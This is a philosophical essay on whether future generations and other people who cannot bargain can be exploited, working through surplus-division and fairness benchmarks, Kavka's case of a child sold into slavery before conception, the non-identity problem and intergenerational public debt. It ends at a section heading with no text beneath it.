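# Can People Who Cannot Bargain Be Exploited? Future Generations, Humanity as a Whole and AI

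## What exploitation is, and why the power to bargain seems to matter

To exploit someone, in the sense that concerns moral and political philosophers, is to take unfair advantage of them. The standard examples are deals in which one party uses the other's weak position to get better terms than it should. A factory owner hires desperate workers at very low wages, or a trader charges a hiker lost in the desert a fortune for a bottle of water. The victim usually agrees to the deal, and may well be better off than without it.

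Many people have no say in the decisions that affect them most. People living two centuries from now will inherit whatever climate, debts and institutions the living leave them. Humanity as a whole bears the risk of any sufficiently dangerous technology, and it has no contract with the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can exploit such people, or can only harm them, rob them or put them at risk. Brouwer (2025), in *Exploiting Posterity*, calls exploitation between generations relatively underexplored, and Mulkeen (2023), in *Intergenerational Exploitation*, connects it with growing unease about the public debts that older generations leave to younger ones. Whether people who cannot bargain can be exploited depends largely on whether a bargain is part of what exploitation is, or only a feature of its best-known examples.

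### Kinds of exploitation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) separates transactional from structural exploitation. Transactional exploitation is unfairness in a particular exchange, such as one sweatshop's contract with one worker. Structural exploitation is unfairness in the rules and institutions behind many exchanges. In Karl Marx's theory, the most famous structural one, workers must sell their labour or starve because capitalists own the means of production, however decent any single employer may be. The two kinds can occur together, since unfair rules leave people open to unfair treatment by a particular buyer or employer.

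Exploitation can also be harmful or mutually beneficial. A victim of sex trafficking ends up worse off than she was before and than she was entitled to be, whereas the hiker who buys the water benefits by surviving. Philosophers have focused mostly on cases like the hiker's, because fraud, force or injury is usually enough to explain what is wrong in the harmful ones. It can be hard to tell which kind of exploitation is at issue with future people, since a policy that damages their world may also determine who is born (the non-identity problem).

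### A surgeon's fee

Suppose surgeons in a competitive market charge $2,000 for a certain operation. A patient needs it urgently, only one surgeon is within reach, and that surgeon asks for $50,000. The patient would pay up to $100,000 rather than go without, so she agrees.

Assume that $2,000 is also the least the surgeon would take. Economists call such a limit a reservation price, the worst price at which a party would still prefer a deal to no deal. The difference between the two reservation prices, here $98,000, is the surplus, the total gain from making the deal. At a price of $50,000, the surgeon gets $48,000 of the surplus and the patient gets $50,000. So the patient consents and gains more than the surgeon does. Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Exploitation* (1996) later writers often return to, held that a doctor who overcharges for a life-saving operation still exploits the patient.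 *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation* (Rendall 2011) builds on that case in an argument about future people.

It is hard to say what makes the fee unfair. Splitting the surplus equally would put the price at $51,000, so by that standard the surgeon has undercharged. The mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which picks the price that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, also yields $51,000 if both parties value each extra dollar alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker example, in which a hiker who values survival at $1 million pays $1,000 for water that is worth almost nothing to the seller. The hiker captures 99.9% of the surplus, so if exploiting someone meant taking most of the surplus, the hiker would be exploiting the seller.

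Dividing the surplus has another problem. The calculation starts from what each party would have without a deal, so desperation raises the "fair" price. If the patient had valued the operation at $200,000, the equal split would have set the price at $101,000. Because the method builds the patient's weakness into the fair price, it is a poor way to find out whether the surgeon took advantage of that weakness.

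Wertheimer's fairness benchmark avoids this. On his view, the fair price is the one the operation would have in a hypothetical competitive market where buyer and seller both know what they are doing and neither is under special pressure, which here is $2,000. The patient is $50,000 better off than she would be without the operation, but $48,000 worse off than she would be at the fair price. Much of the disagreement over whether exploitation "harms" its victims arises because people have different comparisons in mind.

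The idea is old. John Locke thought in 1661 that a merchant could charge more for corn in famine-struck Dunkirk than in Ostend, because general scarcity had raised the market price there. But he held that if anchors sell for 100 pounds, it is unjust to demand 5,000 from the captain of a ship in distress, because one buyer's predicament does not justify a higher price.

In *Are we all exploiters?*, Ferguson (2020) criticizes how Wertheimer's benchmark treats information and pressure. Ferguson points out that people who invest in gathering information may be entitled to a return on it, and that some pressure is innocent. For example, a seller need not give a discount to someone who will pay more for an apple because they forgot breakfast. Ferguson thinks the charitable reading of the benchmark is the price in a *just* market. This is probably right, but it means we need a theory of justice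 before we can say what anything should cost.

The difficulty is worse when people cannot bargain. Future people do not buy a stable climate from the living, so it has no market price. The usual substitute is a hypothetical bargain, meaning the terms that the absent party would accept if it could negotiate. This test can mislead if used carelessly, because people can accept unfair terms. The surgeon's patient, for example, did accept $50,000. Rendall argues that even if future generations would agree to a bargain, it does not follow that they get enough. A hypothetical bargain tests fairness only if we imagine the absent party with some bargaining strength as well as a voice.

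### Unfairness, disrespect and domination

Most philosophers explain the wrong of exploitation by its unfairness. On this view, the surgeon wrongs the patient by gaining $48,000 that the patient should have kept. But unfair prices are common. Ferguson gives the example of a daily bus ticket, say $5 return. The ride's value to him changes with the weather and his teaching timetable, while the fare stays the same, so on most days the price is unfair either to him or to the bus company, and nobody can tell which. It would be strange to call all those journeys exploitation.

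Ruth Sample argues that exploitation is wrong because it fails to respect the exploited person's value. An exploiter sees someone's need as a chance to profit, where a decent person would see a reason to help. Sample counts three ways of failing to respect a person's value: neglecting what they need for their wellbeing, taking advantage of an injustice against them, and putting a price on some part of them that should not be for sale. Her account fits the surgeon case well. It fits less well when nobody is in need, as when a rich man buys another rich man's yacht at an unfairly low price.

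Nicholas Vrousalis thinks exploitation is essentially domination that the exploiter uses to enrich himself. In his leading example, A finds B at the bottom of a pit and could rescue her at no loss to himself, but will do so only if she works for him for a dollar a day for the rest of her life. B accepts and is better off than in the pit, but A has used her helplessness to get a lifetime of cheap labour. Vrousalis even says that exploitation need not involve unfairness at all. Ferguson replies that if A asked a fair price for the rescue, it is hard to see what exploitation would be left. This is a good reply, but it shows only that power without unfairness is not enough for exploitation. Power may still be what distinguishes the surgeon from the bus company. Most people seem to think exploitation involves both power and unfairness. In *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation*,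 Ferguson reports a study in which people across the political spectrum understood exploitation as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes.

The choice between these accounts matters for people who cannot bargain. If unfairness is enough for exploitation, one needs to identify only a gain, a loser and a benchmark. If exploitation is a dividend of domination, one has to show that the stronger party has power over the weaker and benefits from that power. Vrousalis concludes that generations who are never alive at the same time cannot exploit one another, because the labour of later generations cannot benefit earlier ones. Brouwer accepts the domination account but rejects this conclusion. He thinks Vrousalis defines the exploiter's benefit too narrowly, as labour. He also thinks the living clearly dominate their successors, because their power is one-sided, their successors depend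 on it entirely, and hardly anything constrains it.

### Thieves and exploiters

The strongest reason for thinking that absent people cannot be exploited comes from a contrast the political theorist Robert Goodin draws between exploiters, who enlist their victims' cooperation, and thieves, who do not. A pickpocket only needs the owner of the wallet not to notice, but the surgeon needs the patient to agree, and the sweatshop owner needs the workers to turn up. Steiner makes a related point about property in *Exploitation Takes Time*. A robber violates the victim's ownership rights, whereas exploited people do not own what the exploiter gains or withholds, just as an underpaid worker never owned the missing part of the wage.

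This leads easily to a sceptical argument. Exploiters gain through their victims' cooperation. People who do not exist yet do not cooperate with those who profit at their expense, and neither do the billions who have never heard of a risk that some company has created for them. So whoever profits at their expense is imposing on them, taking from them or endangering them. These wrongs may be grave, perhaps graver than exploitation, but they are different from it, and calling them "exploitation" would only obscure the difference.

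The sceptic's argument relies on a line between theft and exploitation, and that line is disputed. Rodgers argues in *Exploitation as Theft* that capitalists steal some of the value to which workers are entitled. If that is right, the same act can be both exploitation and theft. Goodin's wider theory also fits poorly with the sceptic's conclusion. For Goodin, exploiting people means playing for advantage when it is inappropriate to do so, in breach of a duty to protect the vulnerable, whatever made them vulnerable. He says one should not play for advantage against people who are unable to play at all, and these presumably include at least some who cannot bargain.

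Structural accounts tie exploitation even less closely to cooperation. The economist John Roemer defines exploitation between groups, without requiring any particular deal. Roughly, group A exploits group B if A dominates B and if, were B to withdraw from society with its proper share of the assets, B would do better and A would do worse. An example from Jon Elster shows why Roemer needed the domination condition. A puritan group works hard only because it enjoys the sight of lazy neighbours whom it believes to be damned. If the neighbours withdrew with an equal share of the assets, they would do better, and the puritans would lose their motive to work and do worse. Without the domination condition, the puritans would count as exploiters, even though they merely benefit from their neighbours' existence and nobody is taking advantage of anybody.

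The surgeon's case challenges the sceptic's argument more directly if the patient arrives unconscious. The surgeon operates without her agreement, saves her, and later sends a $50,000 bill that a court will enforce. She is still $50,000 better off than if the surgeon had left her alone, but $48,000 worse off than at the competitive fee. If the surgeon took unfair advantage of the patient who could have refused, it is hard to believe that he did not also take unfair advantage of this patient, who could not. This suggests that the definition of exploitation does not require a bargain. Part of Goodin's contrast still holds, however, because the unconscious patient does eventually pay. The charge of exploitation is most convincing when absent people will one day work, pay or obey for the stronger party's benefit. The sceptic has a better case when they merely suffer a side effect.

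The lack of a bargain can also make the stronger party's conduct harder to defend. Ferguson (2024) argues in *Exploitation's grounding problem* that morally valid consent overrides the wrong of unfair terms, because people can waive their claims, including a claim to a fair price. On this view, an unfair but mutually beneficial deal is wrong only if something has invalidated the consent. That would excuse many hard bargains, but only where there was consent. The non-worseness claim has a similar limit. It holds that if A has a right not to deal with B at all, then a deal that benefits both cannot be worse than no deal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, the claim covers only consensual dealings with no ill effects on outsiders. A person who cannot answer has not consented, and the living cannot avoid affecting future generations.

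### Exploiting without meaning to

Steiner (2017) argues in *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice* that, inasmuch as exploitation is a form of injustice, people can commit it without intending to. Few voters or shareholders set out to take advantage of the unborn, so there would be very little exploitation between generations if it had to be intended. Steiner's claim fits his general theory, in which A exploits B when, because of an earlier injustice, A gains more from a deal and B gains less than they otherwise would have. Someone other than A may have committed that injustice. If a worker accepts $2 an hour only because a third party has wrongly closed off her other sources of work, her employer profits from that wrong even if he has never heard of it. What she should have received depends on her rights, which his state of mind does not alter.

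Ferguson objects that calling someone an exploiter blames them, and that blame requires more than an unfair result. He therefore adds a second condition, that the exploiter believes the gain wrongs the other party or is culpably unaware that it does. Slaveholders who sincerely believed in a natural hierarchy of races still count as exploiters, because the evidence against that belief was in front of them. Neither philosopher requires a plan to exploit, but their disagreement matters for large groups. On Steiner's view, it does not matter whether the beneficiaries know how they affect later people. On Ferguson's, it matters what they had reason to know and whether they can be blamed as a group. He thinks a group can be blamed only if it acts as an agent, which a company or government does but a generation does not.

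### Three ways of being unable to bargain

Some people cannot bargain because they do not exist yet. This is a special problem for contractarians, who derive moral rules from what self-interested people would agree to for their mutual benefit. *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (1999) says the core of the problem is that the present generation has nothing to gain from saving for later ones, and that later ones cannot threaten it. Future people also cannot hold out for a better offer, walk away or gain bargaining power by organising.

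Others exist but are too many and too dispersed to organise. Suppose that fumes from a factory cost each of a million households $20 a year. Together they lose $20 million a year, enough to hire excellent lawyers. But no household has reason to spend much more than $20 on the fight, and each would rather the others paid, so the factory's owner never has to negotiate with them. Unlike the unborn, these people could in principle acquire bargaining power, through a vote, an association or a lawsuit on behalf of them all.

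Finally, the person who negotiates or litigates for others may have interests that differ from theirs. If the unconscious patient's brother signs for the $50,000, and he is the surgeon's business partner, there has been a negotiation and a signature, and from the outside it looks like an agreement. Trustees, lawyers and governments can have the same conflict of interest without being dishonest, simply because their pay or re-election depends on someone other than the people they represent. The three conditions often occur together. Future people, for example, are also very numerous, and the living choose who speaks for them.

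### Four questions

Whether an arrangement exploits people who cannot bargain depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What does the stronger party gain from the other's inability to bargain? Profit from someone's bad luck is not enough. If an arsonist burns down a house and a builder replaces it at the normal price, the builder gains from the crime and exploits nobody. The surgeon's extra $48,000, by contrast, exists only because the patient had nowhere else to go.

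2. What does the weaker party get, and against which benchmark? The same operation leaves the patient $50,000 up or $48,000 down. For people with no market to consult, the choice of benchmark may decide the whole matter.

3. Does anything stand in for agreement? Candidates include a vote, a statute, a hypothetical bargain and tacit consent, which is agreement inferred from the fact that someone goes along. Each needs a reason why it should bind a person who never gave it.

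4. Who could speak for the absent party? It also matters who chooses that representative, who pays them, and whether they can refuse a bad offer.

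## A child sold into slavery before conception

Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) describes a couple who want $50,000 for a yacht. A wealthy man offers them the money if they conceive a child and hand it over to him at birth as a slave. They sign a contract that nobody can break or evade, and then conceive a son. His life as a slave is hard but worth living, and if asked, he would say he was glad to exist. Most readers agree with Kavka that the couple's conduct is outrageous, but it is much harder to explain what they did wrong and whom they wronged.

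The case is a puzzle only because the contract is unbreakable. If the couple could change their minds after the birth, handing over the boy would make an existing person worse off than he could have been. Kavka puts the whole decision before conception, when the boy does not exist and so cannot refuse.

### Why the boy seems to have no complaint

If the couple had turned the money down, they might have stayed childless, or they might have conceived a child at another moment, from another sperm cell, and that child would have been a different person. Derek Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, defends a cautious version of this claim: if someone's parents had not conceived them within a month of the actual date, that person would never have existed. So the boy could not have been born free. Since his life is worth living, the contract was not worse for him than never existing.

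This is the non-identity problem, and it arises without slavery too. In Parfit's best-known example, a girl of fourteen has a baby and, because she is so young, gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Kavka imagines a pill that heightens sexual pleasure if a woman takes it before intercourse, but causes a mild birth defect, such as a missing thumb. Pausing to swallow the pill changes which child she conceives, so the child born without a thumb would not have existed if she hadn't taken it. Parfit also applies the problem to a community that depletes its resources, lives slightly better for two centuries and leaves its successors much worse off for many centuries. The policy affects who marries whom and when they conceive, so after a century or two, nobody is alive who would have existed under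 a policy of conservation.

The philosopher David Boonin puts the reasoning into five premises, which *Rights, Virtue, and David Boonin's Defense of the Implausible Conclusion* reproduces. Adapted to Kavka's case, the premises are as follows.

1. The contract does not make the boy worse off than he would otherwise have been.
2. An act harms someone only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
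3. The contract harms nobody else.
4. An act that harms nobody wrongs nobody.
5. An act that wrongs nobody is not wrong.

It follows that the couple did nothing wrong. Boonin accepts conclusions of this kind and defends them against six critics in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem* (2019). He thinks our intuitions mislead us because a low quality of life nearly always means that someone has made a person worse off, and we forget that these cases are exceptions. M. A. Roberts replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Nonidentity Problem* that people who have this distinction clearly in mind still think depletion is wrong.

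Parfit rejects the fifth premise. He holds that when two outcomes would contain the same number of people, the one in which people have a lower quality of life is worse, even if it is worse for no one. This explains why the girl should have waited, but it does not settle Kavka's case if the couple would otherwise have stayed childless, because then the numbers differ. Parfit's principle also leaves out the $50,000, although the money is much of what makes the couple's conduct so repellent. Someone who thinks the couple exploited the boy will want to reject the fourth premise instead, and say that they wronged him without harming him.

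### Too little, and too high a price

Kavka had two objections to the contract. First, a slave's life falls below the decent minimum that everyone's life ought to reach. Second, he wrote, the parents exploit their "unearned position of control over life" to extort unfair terms for using it. He compared this to finding water during a drought and selling it for an extortionate sum.

The pill case shows why he needed the objection about price. A person can live very well without a thumb, so if taking the pill is wrong, it cannot be because the child's life falls below a decent minimum.

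In his reply, also from 1982, Parfit concentrated on another part of Kavka's argument, that the couple use their child as a means to an end. If this is what is wrong with the contract, Parfit said, it gives us no objection to depleting resources or burying nuclear waste, because people who do these things are not using future people and would gain just as much if nobody came after them. Rendall answers that this does not address the complaint about unfair terms, since someone can take too much from people without using them. He is right about Kavka's argument, but he still has to show that the terms are unfair, given that the boy would have agreed to them.

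### What the boy would accept

In this example, never existing has a value of 0, life as a slave 5 and life as a free person 80. If the boy could negotiate before his conception, he would accept slavery, because 5 is more than 0. He would also accept a life worth 1. He would refuse only a life not worth living, so his acceptance would not show whether an offer was generous or outrageous.

The boy is in a weak bargaining position because his parents can replace him. Suppose they would get 30 from the sale and 20 from raising a free child, with childlessness as 0 for them too. If he were the only child they could have, they would also lose something if he refused. Nash's bargaining solution would then favour freedom, since the product of the two sides' gains would be 80 × 20 = 1,600, against 5 × 30 = 150 for slavery. But if he refuses, some other possible child will accept slavery, so the parents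 can count on getting 30 whatever he does. Raising him as a free person would leave them 10 worse off than turning him down, so they would never agree to it, and the most he can get is 5.

Rendall therefore compares the couple to a monopolist. They can choose among "customers", whereas the boy can be born only on their terms. Rendall then imagines a market in which children could also choose among prospective parents. Since nearly all parents would offer a free life, the boy could turn down 5 and get about 80 elsewhere. His preferences would be the same but his alternatives would be better, so his willingness to accept 5 from a monopolist is no evidence that 5 is fair.

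One might object that there are infinitely many possible children, who would undercut one another by offering their thumbs or their freedom for the chance to exist. Rendall answers that most parents do not want their children's thumbs, since part of what they get from parenthood is seeing the child use all ten digits. This is true, but it means the market gives the right answer only because most parents are decent. In a society where most parents sold their children, the going rate for existence would be slavery. Rendall sees this danger, and cites Sample's observation that the going rate for marriage is an unequal share of the housework. He thinks the parental market is less suspect, because most people get to be both children and parents, and because custom gives children the larger share. He may be right, but then the fairness benchmark is a view about what parents owe their children,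 and the market is only a rough guide to it.

### Enough, and a fair share

Rendall's own view combines two duties. We must leave future people enough, and we must also leave them their fair share.

He ranks three aims under the duty to leave enough. The first is to minimise the proportion of lives that are not worth living. The second is to bring existing people up to a sufficient standard of life in preference to adding new people. The third is to maximise the proportion of new lives that are sufficient. He uses proportions because the surest way to minimise the *number* of bad lives is to have no children, while maximising the number of sufficient lives would favour an overcrowded world of people just above the threshold.

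The priority for existing people also deals with a further problem. Suppose a parent has four children, two of whom have severe disabilities and fall below the threshold. A pay rise could buy home care for one of them, raising the proportion of children above the threshold from 2/4 to 3/4. The same money could instead support five additional healthy children, raising the proportion to 7/9. The second option produces the higher proportion, but most people would think the parent ought to pay for the care.

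Rendall thinks having enough matters more than having a fair share. But a duty to leave enough does not forbid the pleasure pill, and it would let the living leave later generations much poorer than themselves so long as nobody was destitute, so Rendall adds a separate duty of fairness. Parents who create a life create a surplus and bear some burden in doing so. They may expect something in return, but no more than their fair share of the surplus. The yacht-buying couple breach both duties, because they leave their son too little and take too much. The woman who takes the pill breaches only the duty of fairness, because she leaves her child enough but takes something she has no right to.

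Being free to stay out of a relationship does not entitle people to set any terms they like within it. One could object that the couple were free to have no child, which would have given the boy 0, so it cannot be wrong to give him 5, which he prefers. Parfit replies with the example of a stranger who is about to lose both arms. You may refuse to save them if doing so would require a great sacrifice. But if you decide to make the sacrifice, and could as easily save both arms as one, it would be wrong to save only one, even though the stranger prefers one arm to none. Wertheimer makes a similar point about marriage. Nobody has to marry, but people who do ought to share the burdens fairly.

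Another of Rendall's examples, adapted from Doran Smolkin, is a weaker test of whether there can be exploitation without harm. A poor couple have a daughter who will have to work from the age of fourteen to help support the family. We do not blame them, but we would if they gave her the same upbringing and spent her earnings on luxuries for themselves. Rendall concludes that they would be exploiting her. No doubt they would, but they would also be making her worse off in the ordinary way, because they could have spent the money on the same girl after her birth. The pill is a better test because nobody could have given that particular child a thumb.

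### Waiving a right in order to exist

Another way to reject the fourth premise is to appeal to rights. James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can violate someone's rights without making them worse off. Suppose an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saves Smith's life, but it still violates his right not to suffer discrimination. In the same way, the couple violate their son's right not to be a slave, whatever he gains by being born.

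Unlike the airline, which could have respected Smith's right by selling him a ticket, the couple could not have had this boy and kept him free. A defender of rights therefore has to say that it is wrong to create someone who will have a right that nobody can fulfil. Parfit doubts this, citing a letter to *The Times*. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man whose mother was fourteen when he was born wrote in anger, taking the politician to mean that his birth was a mistake. He admitted that his childhood had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit thinks such a man can waive any right to a better start, and that the waiver undermines the objection to what his mother did. The slave boy could presumably waive his right too.

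Rendall begins his reply with an example from Arthur Kuflik in which 1,000 people apply for 10 flats. If applicants may waive their right to a habitable home, some will, and landlords will choose them. Suppose a habitable flat is worth 80 to a tenant, a squalid one 5 and no flat 0. Ten tenants get 800 in total without waivers but only 50 with waivers, though the ten may be entirely different people in each case. Each tenant who signs a waiver is glad to have done so, since otherwise someone else would have got the flat. Yet tenants as a class are 750 worse off, and the landlords have saved on repairs. Individuals can thus gain from a bargain that gives their group less than its share.

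A familiar reason for making rights inalienable is to stop people from undercutting one another. A minimum wage does this for workers, though it may shut out some who would gladly work for less. Rendall thinks we should likewise not let future people sign away a right, even if each of them would do so in order to exist.

Jeffrey Reiman offers a different answer to the waiver. He imagines all present and future people choosing principles together without knowing who they will turn out to be. These people have an interest in being born healthy and free, but none in being born as one particular person. Rendall adds that a mother's threat to have a different child would therefore be empty, because the child could dismiss it and be born as somebody else. That seems right for people who do not know who they are, but the actual boy does know, and he may care a great deal about being himself.

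An account based on rights may also condemn the wrong people. Roberts describes an enslaved couple who cannot escape and know that any child of theirs will be a slave. If it is wrong to create someone whose right to freedom nobody will respect, this couple act wrongly by having a baby, which is hard to believe. An exploitation account, such as the one Liberto proposed in 2014, avoids this implication because the enslaved parents take no unfair advantage of their child, though their owner does. The couple with the yacht do take unfair advantage of their child, and a waiver does not help them if this kind of unfair pressure is what makes waivers suspect.

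### Who is worse off?

Rendall acknowledges that the comparison with tenants is imperfect, because the applicants whom the landlords turn away have a grievance, while children who are never conceived do not exist to have one. He tries to resolve this with an example from Joel Feinberg, who had trouble seeing whom ticket scalpers wrong. The baseball team gets the price it asked for, the buyers are delighted to have seats, and other fans miss out only because they would not pay as much. Rendall answers that the scalpers take part of the surplus that buyers ought to keep, which leaves buyers as a class worse off even though these particular buyers do better.

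But different people can fit the description "buyers as a class", and Parfit had already identified the problem with such descriptions. The fourteen-year-old's decision was in a sense worse for "her child", if the phrase covers any child she might have had. Parfit compares this to a general who always makes his the winning side. The general might do this by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose, and only winning battles shows military skill. "Future people get less than their share" is similarly ambiguous, because it can be true even if nobody gets less than they could have had. Rendall ends up calling such acts "impersonally unjust", which is reasonable. But exploitation is done to somebody, so an injustice without a victim does not obviously qualify.

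The charge of exploitation is stronger if the boy makes it on his own behalf rather than on behalf of the class. He can say that his parents owed freedom to any child they chose to have, that he is the child they had, and that they sold his freedom for a yacht. He need not claim that he would have been better off if they had refused the money, just as the surgeon's patient need not claim that she would have been better off without the operation. The cases still differ, because the surgeon could have charged the same patient $2,000, whereas this boy could never have had his freedom. Whether that difference is decisive depends on whether parents can owe a child something that this particular child could never have had. It seems plausible that they can, but Boonin would deny it.

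David Heyd would reject these numbers. He holds that we cannot compare how someone fares in life with how they would have fared had they never existed, because then there would be nobody to fare well or badly. If he is right, we should not have counted non-existence as 0, the boy has no reservation price, and we cannot set up the hypothetical bargain. Heyd concludes that the couple did not wrong the boy, and that their choice was neither morally wrong nor morally permissible. But without a value for non-existence, the couple can no longer use their best defence, that the boy gained from the deal and would have agreed to it. Heyd's view does less damage to the complaint about price, because that complaint compares 5 with 80, and both numbers stand for lives.

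One can also treat existence as a benefit without treating non-existence as a loss. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) suggests that an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. A free child would get 80 and the slave gets 5, so having the free child would have been better in both ways. Again, this shows what was wrong with the choice but not that anybody exploited the boy.

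Dennis Earl raises a more sweeping objection in *Ontology and the Paradox of Future Generations* (2011). Earl argues that we can have obligations only to those who exist, that future generations do not exist, and so that we have no obligations to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* gives the usual reply that future people will have rights when they exist, that those rights will depend on their interests at that time, and that what we do now can affect those interests. The boy had no rights when his parents signed the contract, but he has them by the time he is carrying his master's water, and the contract prevents anyone from honouring them.

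### From one child to distant generations

Even if the couple exploited their son, a generation that uses up resources may not be exploiting its successors. Woodward describes a case between these two. The Acme Corporation runs a chemical plant that is profitable only if it disposes of its pollutants dangerously. Two people meet at the plant and conceive a child, who develops cancer from the pollution but whose life is worth living. Without the pollution he would never have existed. Acme did not set out to create him and has no use for him, but it profited by disposing of its pollutants in a way that gave him cancer.

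Rendall thinks it would be absurd for Acme to reply that it made his existence possible and that the cancer was what he gave in return, because we all affect who is born, all the time, and ask for nothing. If I delay your mother for five minutes in the supermarket, she may conceive you that evening instead of someone else, but you owe me nothing. Parents at least make some sacrifice to create a life, whereas Acme creates no surplus at all. Rendall compares Acme to a trustee who diverts a legacy to whichever heir will pay a bribe.

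This applies the complaint about fairness to resource depletion, where the living take more than their share of an inheritance. But Rendall concedes that exploitation usually connotes using people, and that we mostly cannot use our distant descendants. He suggests it may be more exact to describe us as exploiting our position at their expense. That grants much of Parfit's original point, since what the living do to distant generations is unfair in the way the slave contract is, but lacks the feature that makes the contract most clearly exploitative.

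Unfairness cannot explain every bad case of depletion either. A generation might waste a resource and gain nothing by it. Or its successors might lose a great deal but, thanks to new technology, still be much better off than the people who used the resource up. Parfit thinks that on any plausible theory these successors have no right to be richer still. There may be good reasons to conserve the resource for them, but it would be odd to call them exploited. Exploitation is a more natural description when the living borrow money to spend on themselves and later taxpayers have to work to pay it back.

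## Public debt and climate costs passed to later generations

When a government borrows money for thirty years, many of the people who will repay it are too young to vote, and some do not exist yet. The borrowers need these people, because nobody would make such a loan to a country that would soon have no taxpayers. Resource depletion is different, because the living would usually gain just as much from it if nobody came after them. A sceptic can still reply that the borrowers are only passing a cost on to later people, which is not exploitation.

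### A club that outlasts its members

The political philosopher Christopher Bertram offered an account of such cases in 2009. As Mulkeen presents it, people exploit those they cooperate with if they knowingly arrange things so that rewards are out of proportion to effort. A cooperative scheme can outlast everyone who belongs to it at a given time, as a football club does, so members can shirk at the expense of others they will never meet. Suppose each generation of members should spend 100 on maintaining the stands, but one generation enjoys the stands its predecessors looked after, spends nothing, and leaves the next with repairs costing 200. On Bertram's view, it has exploited its successors. If a generation damages the world of a later one with which it shares no cooperative scheme, he calls that unjust but not exploitative.

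Mulkeen objects that generations who are never alive together exchange nothing. An employer and a worker can respond to each other's decisions about a wage, but generations that died before the living were born never made them an offer. Mulkeen adds that a lack of reciprocity is not enough for exploitation, because gifts are one-sided too, and that a duty to repay every benefit would overwhelm later generations with obligations for things they never asked for.

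The point about gifts is easy to answer, because someone who gives a present bears the cost himself, and Bertram need only condemn people who put the cost on others. The point about exchange is harder, but the surgeon's unconscious patient exchanged nothing either, and her bill was still exploitative. The football club case seems to lack a different element, which is the exploiter's need for the exploited. The lazy members would have saved their 100 even if the club had folded the day they left, so they did not need their successors for anything.

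One might say that the members owed their successors the upkeep anyway, because they had received it from their predecessors. Karnein (2015), in *Climate Change and Justice between Nonoverlapping Generations*, discusses this idea as indirect reciprocity, which requires each generation to do for the next roughly what the last one did for it. Karnein finds it too undemanding, and it does seem to require little of people whose own predecessors did little. It also explains why the members behaved unjustly without showing that they used anybody.

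Other philosophers think that we depend on our successors more than the football club example suggests. McCormick (2009), in *Intergenerational Justice and the Non‐reciprocity Problem*, points out that generations overlap continuously and that the old depend on the young. Corvino (2022), in *Why we need future generations*, argues that future people benefit us now, because expecting them to exist lets us maintain a forward-looking economy that preserves capital. Wiseman (2025), in *On synchronic direct intergenerational reciprocity*, replies that this is not the relation that theories of justice as reciprocity require. Even if Wiseman is right about reciprocity, exploitation may require only that one side's gain depends on the other side being there.

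Later generations can also benefit earlier ones through the people in between. Broome and Foley (2016), in *A World Climate Bank*, describe three generations, A, B and C. A and C never meet, but B overlaps with both. If B pays A a higher pension and later collects the extra from C, then C has paid for A's retirement. This is a problem for the view that generations who never meet cannot exploit one another because the later ones cannot benefit the earlier. Public debt works in a similar way on a much larger scale.

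### Agreeing to a loan from before you were born

In Mulkeen's main example, a democratic society borrows £500 billion to pay for the COVID-19 crisis and for deficits in its pension and welfare systems. When the repayments are due, most of generation A, who borrowed the money, have retired or died, and generation B has to pay a large part of the debt. B could refuse only by defaulting, which would bring expensive credit, disrupted trade and probably a recession. Mulkeen calls the exploitation structural because A's advantage comes from political, legal and economic institutions that people could change.

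Mulkeen accepts that an exploiter needs an exchange with the victim, so she has to show that B takes part in one. To do this, she turns to an argument between Thomas Jefferson and James Madison. In September 1789 Jefferson wrote to Madison that a living generation can bind only itself, and that every law should lapse after 19 years unless a new majority re-enacts it. He had calculated from mortality tables that about half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead by then. In *James Madison to Jefferson*, a letter of February 1790, Madison called the idea "a great one" but objected that constantly expiring laws would leave gaps in government, deprive it of the respect that comes with age and give factions something to fight over. He also defended passing on debts, because the dead have improved the earth and whoever enjoys the improvements can fairly be charged for them. A war to repel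 an invader, for example, may benefit people for centuries and take more than 19 years to pay off. Madison thought the essential thing was that the debts against later generations should not exceed the advances that earlier ones had made to them.

That gives B something in return for its payments, but B must also agree to them. Madison thought that people tacitly consent to established laws if they do not revoke them. Mulkeen prefers John Locke's version, in which people who come of age consent to their ancestors' laws by inheriting their land or continuing to live on it. David Hume famously objected that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume said we might as well claim that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

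Mulkeen answers that a lack of good alternatives does not always invalidate consent. A patient who will die unless a surgeon amputates his leg can still consent to the amputation, and sweatshop workers consent even though their alternative is destitution. Mulkeen separates these cases from a robbery at gunpoint using Robert Nozick's distinction between threats and offers. Accepting an offer leaves you better off than you were before it, and you would choose to move from the earlier situation to the new one, whereas giving in to a threat leaves you worse off. Mulkeen thinks B faces an offer, since B would rather have the loan and the vaccines than neither.

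The amputation is a poor analogy because the surgeon asks the patient, who could say no, but nobody asks B, and the money is gone by the time B is old enough to answer. Nor can B give back the benefit of having avoided a recession. B's position is much closer to that of Hume's sleeping passenger.

If B's consent were as binding as Locke thought, B might also have waived any complaint about the terms, as Ferguson thinks people do when they validly consent. Mulkeen therefore needs consent that is strong enough to make the loan an exchange but too weak to excuse it. Sweatshop workers may give such consent. But it seems simpler to admit that people born into a debt never agreed to it, and to deny that exploitation requires agreement.

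### Borrowing 500 and advancing 200

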